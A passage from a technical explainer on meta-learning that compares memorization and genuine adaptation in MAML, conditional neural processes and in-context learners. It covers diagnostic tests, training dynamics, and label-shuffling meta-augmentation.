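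Shuffling the labels keeps pre-update accuracy near chance for any learner. Standard few-shot benchmarks shuffle labels by default, so low pre-update accuracy on them is not evidence that the learner adapts successfully.

Measuring how much the network changes during adaptation has similar limits. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) compared the activations of MAML's hidden layers before and after the inner loop, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no remaining similarity). Earlier work had found a value of only about 0.1 on MiniImagenet. Miranda and colleagues found 0.36 on a set of 200 synthetic regression tasks, yet the error on validation tasks rose as the training error fell. A network can therefore change a great deal and still adapt badly to new tasks. A small value does not prove memorization either, because a network can do well with features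 that hardly change.

High pre-update accuracy is harmless when the query alone also determines the answer on new tasks, for example if dogs are labeled 0 and cats 1 in every task. Forcing the learner to rely on a support set would then only discard useful knowledge.

The most direct evidence comes from measuring accuracy on new tasks before and after adaptation. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) reports this measurement for a network that adapts by changing a fast memory, without computing gradients. On groups of image classes absent from meta-training, its accuracy rose from 20.0%, which is chance, to 48.2% after it had seen each support image once. Ordinary networks trained from scratch on each group, with many passes over the same images, averaged 54.4%. Because the adapting network started at chance, the entire 28-point gain came from the support set.

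### Tests for learners without an update

A CNP adapts to a task without gradient steps, so the engineer can't compare predictions from before and after those steps and has to change the support set instead to see whether the predictions change.

The closest equivalent of pre-update accuracy is accuracy with an empty support set. A CNP averages its encoded examples, but the average of no examples is undefined, so the engineer has to supply a substitute such as a vector of zeros. If the network was not trained on that vector, it may predict poorly for that reason alone, and a memorizing learner will appear to use its data. One solution is to include some empty support sets in training. Another is to keep the support set's usual form but remove the information from it.

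Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested for memorization in a transformer that takes labelled rows of a table as its support set and predicts the missing label of another row. For each query, they filled the support set with copies of the query row, each with a different candidate label. This support set favours no label, so a preference for the right one has to come from the weights. They ran the same test on the model before fine-tuning it, to account for rows whose labels are easy to guess.

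The test detected signs of memorization in eight of ten tables. It separated rows the model had trained on from other rows of the same table with a score of up to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results came from fine-tuning on one table with the same support sets and queries in every epoch. When the model was trained on several tables together, with support sets drawn at random, the number of tables with a detectable signal fell from five to one.

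Their comparison of trained and untrained rows can detect stored records but not memorized tasks, because a learner that has memorized a whole task will do equally well on both kinds of row. To detect memorized tasks, an engineer can compare accuracy on training tasks with accuracy on new tasks, using the uninformative support set for both. High accuracy on the training tasks and chance accuracy on the new ones would indicate a memorization solution.

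#### Swapping in another task's support set

A simpler test is to give the learner a normal support set from another task. In the pose task, the query might be a chair and the support set fifteen labelled pictures of a sofa. A memorizing CNP still gives the chair's correct angle, while a learner that depends on the support set should get it wrong. Swapping in different pictures of the same chair would not distinguish the two, since both would give the same answer as before.

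*Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a robot policy with 2.9 billion parameters that receives demonstrations as it works. At each step, the policy searches the task's pool of 20 demonstrations for the four frames that look most like its current camera image, and retrieves each with the action that the demonstrator took. The policy had trained on 12 of the simulated tasks, and another eight were new to it.

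Li and colleagues replaced each task's demonstrations with those of a different task. Success fell from 26.2% to 0.6% on the new tasks and from 87.9% to 1.7% on the 12 familiar tasks. The 240 paired attempts on the familiar tasks included none where the policy succeeded only with the wrong demonstrations. If the policy had stored those 12 tasks and ignored its support set, its success on them would have stayed high. The drop on the familiar tasks is much better evidence against memorization than the policy's modest score on the new tasks, where it never succeeded on five of the eight even with the right demonstrations.

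The drop exaggerates how much the policy learns from a good demonstration, because the wrong demonstrations can also mislead it. Their frames come with actions, and a policy that copies those actions will do the wrong thing. Li and colleagues also tested the policy with different demonstrations of the correct task. On 19 tasks, the five most useful demonstrations gave 66.4% success and the five least useful gave 43.8%. The researchers had ranked usefulness from trials with other starting positions, so the ranking could not simply fit the test results. The policy evidently responds to details of its support set beyond which task it shows.

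*Robota-Embed* (2026) reports a very different result for another robot policy, whose support set is a clip of a human doing something similar. On five difficult simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 92.8% of 250 trials with a relevant clip and 88.0% with a randomly chosen one. A version that used no clips but had the same amount of extra training succeeded in 86.4%. The relevant clip led to 12 more successes than the random one, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

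A memorizing learner would produce this pattern, but so would a competent policy in a scene where the right action is already clear. To tell them apart, the engineer needs cases where the support set indicates an action the learner would not otherwise take. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) explains that this distinction matters more as models grow, because broad pretraining gives a robot more skills but also strengthens familiar behaviours that may conflict with a new demonstration. A test therefore has to show whether the demonstration can change those behaviours.

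#### Changing the labels

The engineer can also change only the support set's labels and leave its inputs alone. Shuffling the labels at random breaks the connection between each input and its label but keeps the number of times each label occurs. If accuracy stays high after the shuffle, the learner isn't relying on that connection. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses both shuffled and blanked-out labels to check that a transformer learns how inputs map to labels and doesn't merely cluster the inputs.

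Changing the labels consistently is more informative, because it gives an adapting learner a new correct answer to find. If dogs were always 0 and cats always 1 in training, the engineer can swap the two numbers throughout the support set. A learner that takes its labels from the support set will then call a dog 1. A learner that stored the original numbering will still call it 0, even if it uses the support set to recognise the task. In the pose task, the engineer can add 90 degrees to every support label. For a chair whose true angle is 65 degrees, an adaptation solution should then answer 155, while a memorization solution will still answer 65. An answer in between suggests that the learner relies partly on the support labels and partly on what it memorized.

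Experiments on language models show why tests should separate recognizing a task from learning it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the input, for each of these abilities. The prompts contained labelled examples, such as short texts marked positive or negative. When the experimenters scrambled the letters of the texts but kept the labels, disabling the recognition heads severely reduced accuracy, while disabling the learning heads had little effect. The result reversed when they kept the texts and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1. An unchanged prompt lets the model use both abilities, so high accuracy on it doesn't show how much the model learned from the examples.

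Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines TabPFNv2, a transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled rows in its input. At one late layer, each query attends strongly to a few of the labelled rows, and an attention-weighted vote among their labels closely tracks the model's predictions. When the researchers made attention at this layer uniform, so that every labelled row counted equally, average accuracy over 49 datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.49. This is the same accuracy as always choosing the most common class, so the model had no stored answers to use instead.

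An easier test is to query the learner on examples it has just seen. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gave models a set of labelled rows, then the same rows without labels as queries. A model only has to find the matching row and copy its label. Models that did poorly on this test also tended to do poorly on ordinary queries from new datasets. Failure is a clear warning sign, but success shows only that the learner can copy, which isn't enough to predict the label of an input it hasn't seen.

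#### Adding more examples

Accuracy should normally improve as the support set grows. *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization* (2025) evaluates relatives of the CNP on this basis, measuring prediction error for each number of support points. In a Gaussian process, more points reduce the uncertainty and bring the predicted curve closer to the true one, and a well-trained neural process should behave the same way. For a transformer that reads its examples in order, the engineer can plot error against the number of examples from a single long input.

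A rising curve is good evidence that the learner uses its data. The drug-discovery CNP's curve rose, so it probably used its data even though it lost to a query-only baseline. A flat curve may mean that the learner ignores the support set, or that one or two examples already supply everything it needs. In the pose task, one labelled picture can be enough, so even a perfect learner would improve little after that. The curve should therefore start from an empty or uninformative support set.

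### Prompts meta-learned across users

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* applies the support swap to personalised language models. The model's weights stay frozen, and the outer loop learns only a written instruction. Following this instruction, the model turns a user's past choices into a short profile, which it then uses to answer questions about that user. The researchers improved the instruction on 40 training users, used another 30 to choose the best version and tested it on 200 new users for each of two benchmarks. In one, the model predicts which of 15 categories a user would give a news article. In the other, it predicts the user's 1-to-5 rating of a product.

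To test whether the score that guided this process depended on using the right person's history, the researchers recomputed it with profiles built from other users' histories. It fell from 0.833 to 0.800 on the news benchmark and from 0.896 to 0.883 on the ratings benchmark, but neither drop was statistically significant. The paper concludes that the score does not detect whether a history belongs to the user, so optimising it could not produce real adaptation.

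This conclusion is too strong for the data. The comparison used 30 users with two queries each, and the news result is 50 correct answers out of 60 against 48. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to +11.7 points, so the right history could still provide a substantial benefit.

Other results in the same study suggest that the benefit is real. With a hand-written instruction, accuracy on the news benchmark was 74.5% with profiles from users' own histories, 66.5% with profiles from random users and 64.5% with no profile. On the ratings benchmark, the average error was 0.450 with the user's own profile, 0.565 with another user's and 0.500 with none. Another user's profile therefore made the rating predictions worse, which could not happen if the model ignored it. These comparisons cover 200 users per benchmark and are the more reliable support swap.

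The study better supports a narrower claim, that meta-learning the instruction did not help. The final instruction scored 76.5% on the news benchmark, with a ratings error of 0.425, while the hand-written instruction it started from scored 77.5%, with an error of 0.400. An instruction that the researchers optimised entirely on mismatched users and histories did about as well, with 74.0% and 0.425. Varying the number of past choices per user between four and 32 made no consistent difference either, as accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 77.0%.

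This does not quite fit the term memorization, because a short general instruction does not store the answers for 40 users, and the frozen model clearly used the histories. The outer loop failed to improve on an ability the model already had. The profiles may also have conveyed the information poorly, since giving the model 20 of the user's past ratings directly lowered its error to 0.250. These results come from a single preprint that tested one language model on two benchmarks. The robot experiment of Li and colleagues is a more decisive use of the support swap, because the effect was far larger than the noise.

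### How MAML and the CNP fail on new tasks

Memorization damages MAML and the CNP differently. On a new task, a MAML model that has memorized its training tasks still takes gradient steps that respond to the support labels, while a CNP that has memorized them has a decoder that never learned to use the summary of the support data.

The toy model from the description of MAML shows the difference. Suppose it has stored the answer 1 for a training task and is then given a new task that looks the same but whose right answer is 5. With an inner step size of 0.25, the first gradient step moves the weight from 1 to 3 and the second moves it to 4. From the best shared starting weight, 2, the same two steps would have reached 3.5 and then 4.25, so memorization has slowed adaptation but hasn't stopped it. A CNP that had stored the same answer would keep predicting 1, whatever labels the support set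 contained.

Yin and colleagues saw this contrast in their sine-wave experiment, where a code in the input identified each training wave's height. At test time, the waves had new heights and the code was random, so the learner had to work out the height from the support set. Plain MAML's average squared error fell from 0.46 with five support points to 0.13 with ten, while the CNP's barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. The CNP's predicted curves followed the random code, even though the support points showed the correct height.

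MAML improved, but it may still have been memorizing. The regularized version reached 0.16 with five points and 0.06 with ten, and plain MAML needed ten points to do slightly better than the regularized version did with five. Yin and colleagues describe plain MAML's adaptation as slow and attribute this to memorization.

The ordering is the same on the pose task. MAML's average squared error on new objects was 5.39, and the CNP's was 8.48. An ordinary network was also trained on all the objects together, then updated with gradient steps on the new support set. Its error was 7.33, or 6.16 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. MAML's lead over these networks is modest for a method designed specifically to prepare weights for adaptation. The MAML runs also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.31.

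Because of these differences, CNP and MAML need different tests. On new tasks, a memorizing CNP gives the same answers whatever support set it receives, so swapping the support set reveals the memorization. A memorizing MAML changes its answers for almost any support set from a new task, because its stored answers are wrong there and the error drives the gradient steps. Changing the labels on a training task has the same effect, since the new labels contradict the stored answers. A cleaner test for MAML is to swap in a support set from another training task with its labels intact. The stored answers fit that support set too, so the gradient is close to zero, the weights hardly move, and the learner still answers the original queries correctly.

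They also affect what the engineer can do with a trained learner. More support examples or gradient steps may recover some of a memorizing MAML's performance. More examples will not help a memorizing CNP, so the engineer has to retrain it or add gradient steps, which its design was meant to avoid.

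## Why one run memorizes and another adapts: learning rate and random initialisation

The same meta-learner, trained on the same tasks, can memorize the answers in one run and learn to adapt in another. Changing the learning rate or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training tasks, can be enough to cause this. Both solutions lower the training loss, so whichever develops first leaves little error to train the other.

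### How one solution blocks the other

Gradient descent builds an ability only while improving that ability would reduce the remaining error. Early in training on the pose task, the network can reduce its error by getting better at recognising the training objects and recalling their poses, or by getting better at comparing the query with the support images. Progress on either ability leaves less error for the other to remove, which shrinks the gradient that would build the other.

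For a classifier trained on the negative log-probability of the right label, the gradient at that label's output has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the label. If the network reaches a probability of 0.99 from the query alone, this gradient is a fiftieth of its size at 0.5, and any part of the network that reads the support set has to learn from this smaller gradient.

MAML's outer gradient is the query gradient at the adapted weights, multiplied by a factor that describes how the inner step responds to a change in the starting weights. The outer loop needs this factor to improve adaptation. But if the starting weights already solve the training tasks, they barely move in the inner step and the query gradient is close to zero, which makes the outer gradient close to zero too. Yin and colleagues describe such weights as a stationary point of the MAML objective, where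 training can stop.

In a CNP, the encoder produces the summary $r$ and learns only through the decoder $g$. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the summary is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{y}^*}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial r}.$$

The first factor is small once the decoder gets the training queries right, and the second is zero if the decoder's output doesn't depend on the summary. A memorizing CNP is therefore stuck. The encoder can't improve because the decoder doesn't use its summary, and training barely pushes the decoder to start using it because there is hardly any error left.

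Adaptation blocks memorization less strongly than memorization blocks adaptation. A learner that works out a pose by comparing two views will usually be slightly wrong, and a stored pose could remove the remaining error. This would explain why the memorizing runs in the pose experiments reached a lower training error than the adapting ones. It also means that a learner that has adapted may still switch to stored answers late in training.

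### A worked example with two parameters

The following example is our own illustration, not a published experiment. Each task has a target $c$, either −1 or +1. In training, the input $x$ equals $c$, so it reveals the target. The model predicts $wx+b$, and $b$ starts at 0 for every task. The inner loop takes one gradient step of size $a$ on $b$, using one labelled example and half the squared error as the loss. The outer loop learns $w$ and $a$.

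The learner can memorize by setting the weight $w=1$, which gives the right answer from the input alone, or adapt by setting the step size $a=1$, which makes the inner step correct the whole error. Ordinary MAML keeps the step size fixed and learns starting weights from which the step works well. Here, learning $a$ stands in for learning such starting weights.

Before the inner step the model predicts $wc$, which is off by $(1-w)c$. The step moves $b$ by $a(1-w)c$ and leaves an error of $(1-a)(1-w)c$. With $u=1-a$ and $v=1-w$ for the part of each solution still to be learned, the training loss is

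$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,u^2v^2.$$

The loss is zero as soon as either $u$ or $v$ is zero. If the outer loop takes very small steps, with learning rate $r_a$ for $a$ and $r_w$ for $w$, the two parameters change at the speeds

$$\frac{da}{dt}=r_a\,u\,v^2,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=r_w\,u^2\,v.$$

When memorization is half complete and $v$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, $a$ learns at a quarter of the speed it would otherwise have. The same happens to $w$ as $u$ falls. It follows from these equations that

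$$\frac{u^2}{r_a}-\frac{v^2}{r_w}$$

stays constant throughout training, so its starting value determines the result. If it is negative, $u$ reaches zero first and the model adapts. If it is positive, $v$ reaches zero first and the model memorizes.

From $a=0.2$ and $w=0$ with equal rates of 1, the constant is $0.64-1=-0.36$. Training ends with $u=0$ and $v=0.6$, which means $a=1$ and $w=0.4$. Changing either the starting weight or the ratio of the rates can reverse the outcome:

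| Start | Rates | End of training | Solution | Error on a new task with $x=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.2$, $w=0$ | Equal | $a=1$, $w=0.4$ | Adaptation | 0 |
| $a=0.2$, $w=0.5$ | Equal | $a\approx0.38$, $w=1$ | Memorization | 0.62 |
| $a=0.2$, $w=0$ | $r_w$ is four times $r_a$ | $a\approx0.38$, $w=1$ | Memorization | 0.62 |

The training loss is zero in all three rows. The rows differ only on a new task whose input carries no information about the target. There the model has to rely on its inner step, and its error is $1-a$.

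With equal learning rates, the solution that starts closer to completion wins. If $a$ always starts at 0.2 and $w$ starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, $w$ starts above 0.2 in about one run in four, and those runs memorize. Memorization in this model is still a matter of degree, even though the boundary between the two outcomes is exact. When $w$ starts at 0.21, for example, $a$ still reaches 0.87 before the gradient disappears, so the error on the new task is only 0.13.

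#### Changing one learning rate for everything

Most training runs use a single outer learning rate for all the weights. In the example, multiplying $r_a$ and $r_w$ by the same number changes the speed of training but not its path. A single rate can therefore affect the outcome only through the finite size of real steps, noise in the gradients, or the way the optimiser rescales them, none of which the smooth equations include.

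Changing the outer learning rate alone can switch a run between adaptation and memorization. From $a=0.2$ and $w=0$, small steps lead to adaptation. With an outer rate of 2, the first step overshoots to $a=1.8$ and $w=1.28$, and training then settles at $w=1$ and $a\approx1.67$. The model has memorized, and its error on the new task is 0.67. From $a=0$ and $w=0.2$, small steps lead to memorization and the large rate leads to adaptation. So there is no general reason to expect either a high or a low rate to be safer.

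In real training, each gradient also comes from a small batch of tasks, so it is noisy. A higher learning rate makes the resulting jumps larger, and they may carry a run across the boundary. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, which makes different weights move at more similar speeds. If $a$ and $w$ moved at the same speed, the first run in the table would end at $w=0.8$ instead of 0.4. It would still adapt, but would memorize much more on the way.

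### Learning rates in the pose task

Yin and colleagues trained their pose models with outer learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001, and found that training ended in either complete memorization or successful adaptation. They attribute a run's outcome partly to the shape of the loss and partly to the training dynamics, which vary with the random initialisation and gradient noise.

Yin and colleagues' evidence on the learning rate comes from regularized models. When they penalised the information in the network's activations (the numbers it computes from the query image), the solution it reached depended on the learning rate. A model with a penalty on the information in its weights reached the adaptation solution at every rate tested. They suspect that the activation penalty can fail because a network can pass a finished answer through the restricted activations with little penalty. The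 experiment doesn't show that changing the rate would have switched an unregularized MAML or CNP from one solution to the other.

Lower training loss went with *higher* error on new objects under the activation penalty, but with lower error under the weight penalty. An engineer can plot training loss against new-task error for any sweep. If the runs that fit the training tasks best do worst on new tasks, some of them have probably memorized, although learner overfitting could produce the same pattern. Pre-update accuracy or a support swap would distinguish the two.

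*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) sweeps a wider range of learning rates, in ordinary training instead of meta-learning. A small GPT-type model learned a parity rule quickly at rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, but failed to learn it at higher rates, up to 0.003. When the model did learn the rule, it went on to memorize its training examples, so high rates went with less memorization only because the model had not learned the task. In a meta-learning sweep, runs that have not learned the training tasks can also look free of memorization.

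### Runs that differ only in their seed

The clearest published comparison of seeds is the pair of MiniImagenet runs by Rajendran and colleagues, in which one run memorized and the other showed learner overfitting. They divided the 64 training classes into fixed groups of five and never changed the order of the labels, which left at most twelve tasks. Each update used four tasks, and the inner loop took five steps.

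Neither of these runs adapted well to held-out classes, so the seed changed only how the learner failed. Test accuracy in this setting was 30.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. Two runs are too few to estimate how often each failure occurs.

Yin and colleagues' results for TAML, the version of MAML that encourages evenly spread predictions before adaptation, show a similar pattern. On 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, its pre-update accuracy averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of 43.1 points. That is close to the largest spread possible for percentages with this average, so most runs must have ended near one extreme or the other. But accuracy on new characters averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the runs with low pre-update accuracy evidently did almost as badly on new characters as the runs that had memorized.

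Plain MAML's accuracy on new characters varies widely in the 5-shot Omniglot experiment, which is the best sign that a random seed can decide whether a run succeeds or fails. The direct evidence for MAML and the CNP is therefore thin: the two modes in the pose task, a few large standard deviations and one pair of plotted runs. Experiments on transformers have tested the competition between memorization and adaptation much more thoroughly, though on artificial tasks.

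### Testing the competition in transformers

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer whose input was 100 items, each labelled −1 or +1, followed by a query that repeated one of them. Each item kept its label throughout training, so the network could either find the matching item in its input and copy the label (in-context learning) or recall the label from its weights (in-weights learning).

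To explain the results, they built a simplified model in which an attention head does the looking up, a separate feedforward network does the remembering, and the two outputs are added together. The speed at which the attention head learns is proportional to $c_1$, the average probability that the feedforward network gives to the wrong label. This begins at about one half and falls as the network memorizes. The time $\tau$ at which the model learns to look up labels satisfies approximately

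$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}=2\int_0^{\tau}c_1(t)\,dt,$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items in the input and $\beta_0$ is how strongly the attention head favours matching items at the start. The left side is the time the head would need if nothing were memorized. The right side works like a clock that runs at full speed at first and slows down as the feedforward network memorizes. If the clock stops before it reaches the value on the left, the model never learns to look up labels.

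Small differences in $\beta_0$ can matter a great deal because it appears in an exponent. With $N=100$, a run needs about 186 units of time to learn to look up labels if $\beta_0$ is 0.3, and about 338 if it is −0.3. If memorization stops this learning at time 250, only the first run will learn to look up labels, however long the second trains.

Nguyen and Reddy checked the theory against the original transformer. For each input length, they trained it from about 100 random seeds, drawing new items at every step so that memorization was impossible. Even then, some runs took much longer than others to learn to look up labels, as the formula predicts. When they used a fixed set of items of about the critical size, the runs split into two groups, one that learned to look up labels fairly early and one that never did.

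Nguyen and Reddy also found that the balance of labels in the input affects how much the outcome depends on the seed. In their usual setup, the labels are random, so one label is often slightly more common than the other, and the query is slightly more likely to have the common one. This weak signal pushes the attention head toward learning in context. When every input contained exactly 50 items of each label, the signal was gone, and the network failed to learn in context on many more seeds. Few-shot classification tasks normally have the same number of examples per class, so they may lack this signal too, but Nguyen and Reddy tested its effect only in their one-layer transformer.

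#### Changing the speed of one route

If the outcome depends on which solution the network learns faster, slowing the learning of one should change the outcome. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A two-layer transformer could either use a sequence to recognise which training chain it came from and recall that chain's probabilities, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. Recalling the stored probabilities is a form of task identification rather than complete memorization, because the network still needs the sequence to recognise the chain.

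The network memorized its training chains when there were few of them and learned the general method when there were more than about 94. Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient on one component that the general method needs, without changing what the network computed. This roughly doubled the number of chains the network needed to learn the general method. Because the network's capacity had not changed, the shift must have come from the speed of learning.

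They also sped up memorization by feeding the identity of the current chain into a late layer of the network, which raised the threshold about tenfold. This test isolates the effect of speed less cleanly, because it also gives the network extra information. But the situation is more familiar to engineers, since a task identifier in the input has a similar effect.

Gibson and colleagues describe a further effect that widens an early lead. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of two routes,

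$$\hat{\pi}=\vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

Training increases the weight of whichever route currently assigns higher probability to the right answer. The same weights scale the routes' gradients, so when $\vartheta$ reaches 0.9, the gradient to route $b$ is multiplied by only 0.1. If the mixture weights change faster than the routes do, a small early lead can decide the result even when the slower route would eventually have been better.

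#### Starting with one solution already in place

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, tested the blocking effect by giving one solution a head start. They trained a two-layer transformer on handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each input contained two labelled characters and a query from one of the same two classes, and every class kept its label throughout training. The stored solution was a hybrid, because the network had stored which label went with the query's class but could give that label only if it appeared in the input.

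They first trained a network on data that only this hybrid could solve, saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy further on ordinary data, which allowed both solutions. The early copies learned from the pairings in the input, at least for a time. The late copies, in which the hybrid had fully formed, never did, although doing so would have helped on the new data.

The same work shows that the two solutions share the network's second layer, so they don't only compete. A new network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer of a network that had ended with the hybrid solution. In a stricter version, they took the second layer from the network trained only on the hybrid task. This layer helped if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not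 earlier or later. Partly learning to store answers can therefore help a network adapt, but the benefit disappears with further training.

To capture both effects, Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model whose main term multiplies the remaining errors of the two solutions, much like $u^2v^2$ in the worked example. The model adds components that both solutions need and a penalty for having both solutions at once. It also makes one solution slower to learn by giving it a vector of 160 numbers to fit, while the other has 20. A race can therefore occur even if every weight has the same learning rate, because a solution that has more to store will tend to be slower.

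The seed can also determine which method of adaptation a network learns. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, reduced the training of simplified transformers to a few interpretable quantities. When several circuits (groups of weights that work together) could each solve a task from its context, the initialisation determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the starting points that led to each. All of these circuits use the context, so the result doesn't show that the seed determines whether a network memorizes or adapts. Musat and colleagues study the competition between memorization and adaptation by analysing the statistics of the training data instead.

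### Choosing seeds, rates and a final model

Several seeds are necessary at every setting that matters, because one run may not be typical. If a quarter of runs adapt, the chance of seeing at least one that adapts is 76% with five runs and 94% with ten. Even five good runs in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that memorizes in up to 45% of runs. The results should list each run separately, with its pre-update accuracy or support-swap score next to its accuracy on new tasks.

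The sweep of learning rates should cover at least a factor of ten and, for MAML, include both the inner and outer rates. Rajendran and colleagues had trouble reproducing Yin and colleagues' pose result for MAML with the weight penalty, even with the public code and the original team's advice on the penalty's settings. They suggest that an inner or outer learning rate, or some other setting, may have been wrong.

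Where the software allows separate learning rates for different parts of the network, varying their ratio is also worth trying. The worked example and the experiment of Gibson and colleagues both suggest lowering the rate for the parts that can predict from the query alone, or at least not lowering it for the parts that process the support set. In a CNP, this could mean a higher rate for the encoder than for the decoder. This is a guess based on transformers and may not hold for CNPs.

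Comparing methods fairly requires tuning the plain version as carefully as the improved one. On the pose task, plain MAML had an error of 5.39 with a standard weight-decay penalty. Rajendran and colleagues reduced it to 3.74 by removing the penalty, which closed about half of the gap to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues reported for their regularized version.

An engineer should choose between runs by their performance on tasks that none of them trained on. Training loss and accuracy on new queries from the training tasks are not substitutes, since a memorizing run does well on both. The engineer needs one set of held-out tasks for choosing the seed, learning rates and stopping point, and another for the final score. In their MiniImagenet experiments, Rajendran and colleagues measured accuracy on validation classes every 1,000 steps and tested the best version on different classes.

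Tasks are hard to spare for validation when there are few of them. A tenth of the fifty pose objects is only five, and a score based on five objects will be noisy. For the pose task, Rajendran and colleagues used a tenth of the training data to choose the outer learning rate and the strength of one remedy, then returned it to the training set for the final runs. This makes good use of scarce data, but a final run may reach a different solution from the runs used to choose the settings. A support swap on the training tasks can check for this without held-out tasks.

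A sweep can only help if some setting leads to adaptation. For each method, Yin and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates by performance on validation tasks, then trained five times. The plain CNP still did no better than guessing on new objects, and the standard deviation of its error was only 0.12. Such a poor and consistent result suggests that the tasks or the training objective are the cause, so another seed is unlikely to fix it.

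## Changing the tasks so that stored answers stop working

When no learning rate or seed leads to adaptation, an engineer can change the training tasks so that the stored answers are no longer right. The usual way is to choose a new random alteration of the labels for each episode and apply it to both the support and query labels. The learner can then no longer determine a query's label from the query alone, but it can work out the alteration from the support examples.

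Rajendran and colleagues call this meta-augmentation and compare it to encryption. The random alteration is the key, and the learner can find it only by looking at how the support inputs are paired with their altered labels. Ordinary data augmentation crops or rotates a picture and keeps its label, which makes several examples out of one. Meta-augmentation instead creates several tasks from one by changing the labels and keeping the pictures.

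### Shuffling class numbers and shifting measurements

In classification, the designer randomly renumbers the classes for each episode, as in the standard few-shot benchmarks. Five classes have 120 possible numberings. If the label is a list of measurements, the designer can randomly reorder the positions in the list for each episode.

A single measurement has nothing to reorder, so Rajendran and colleagues add a random amount $\epsilon$ to every label in the episode:

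$$y_s' = y_s+\epsilon,\qquad y_q'=y_q+\epsilon.$$

Suppose a support image of a chair has the label 40 degrees and a query image of the same chair has the label 65. With a shift of 90 degrees, the labels become 130 and 155. The next time the chair comes up, the shift might be 200, making the labels 240 and 265. A stored answer of 65 is almost always wrong, but the two labels still differ by 25 degrees, so a learner that compares the two views is right every time. Adding 90 degrees to the labels can also test a trained learner, but here the shift is part of the training.

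The support set and the query must share the same shift. If each label had its own shift, the support labels would carry no information about the query's shift, and the training signal would be noise.

A task's examples must be the only part of the input that reveals how it was altered. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes two puzzle-solving networks, HRM and TRM, that train on flipped, rotated and recoloured versions of each puzzle. Each version has its own learned code, which the network receives as an input, so the network can store what to do for each code instead of inferring the change from examples. The codes for versions of one puzzle ended up about as far apart as the codes for different puzzles, which suggests that the network treated the versions as unrelated.

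### How much the learner must take from the support set

Rajendran and colleagues sort augmentations by how they affect the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ of the label given the input. A rotated photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so rotation preserves the entropy. Shuffling or shifting the labels increases the entropy, because the same photograph now appears with different labels.

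Only the second kind prevents memorization. Earlier work rotated handwritten characters and treated each rotation as a new class, which gives the learner more tasks. But if each rotated character keeps its label from one episode to the next, a large enough network can store those labels too.

For alterations of the form $y'=g(\epsilon,y)$, where $\epsilon$ is independent of the data, they prove that

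$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\epsilon),$$

provided that the mapping from $(\epsilon,x,y)$ to $(x,y')$ is one-to-one. The proof is short. If each altered pair $(x,y')$ can have come from only one combination of shift, input and label, its probability is $p(\epsilon)\,p(x,y)$. Taking logarithms and averaging gives $H(X,Y')=H(\epsilon)+H(X,Y)$, and subtracting $H(X)$ from both sides gives the result.

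The premise holds when the input determines the original label and the alteration is a shift. If a picture's true angle is 65 degrees and its altered label is 155, the shift must have been 90. A shift chosen from four equally likely quarter turns therefore adds exactly 2 bits. A shift chosen uniformly from the full circle adds about 6.6 bits if we measure angles to a hundredth of a circle.

The premise fails for shuffled class numbers because the mapping is not one-to-one. If the altered label of a dog is 3, any of 24 numberings could have produced it. Choosing one of the 120 numberings of five classes takes $\log_2 120\approx 6.9$ bits, but a label with five possible values can hold at most $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$. Rajendran and colleagues note that the theorem cannot apply when the label has too little capacity left for the added entropy. They consider this no concern in practice because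 most datasets have one label per input, but a five-class label has too little capacity even then.

The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because shuffling makes all five labels equally likely and so raises the entropy of each label to its maximum of 2.3 bits. The remaining 4.6 bits matter only for the episode as a whole. Five queries, one from each class, can be labelled in 120 ways, so their labels together carry 6.9 bits. With two classes there are only two numberings, and the theorem holds exactly, with a gain of 1 bit.

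With five classes, a designer could satisfy the theorem by adding the same random amount to every class number, wrapping round after the last. This would be a worse augmentation than freely shuffling the numbers, because one labelled picture of a familiar class would reveal the numbers of all five classes instead of just its own.

#### What the learner can still store

In a report that NeurIPS (2020) published alongside the paper, a referee asked what recovering the key would look like inside MAML and the CNP. The referee also found that the encryption account fits the regression experiments better than the classification ones.

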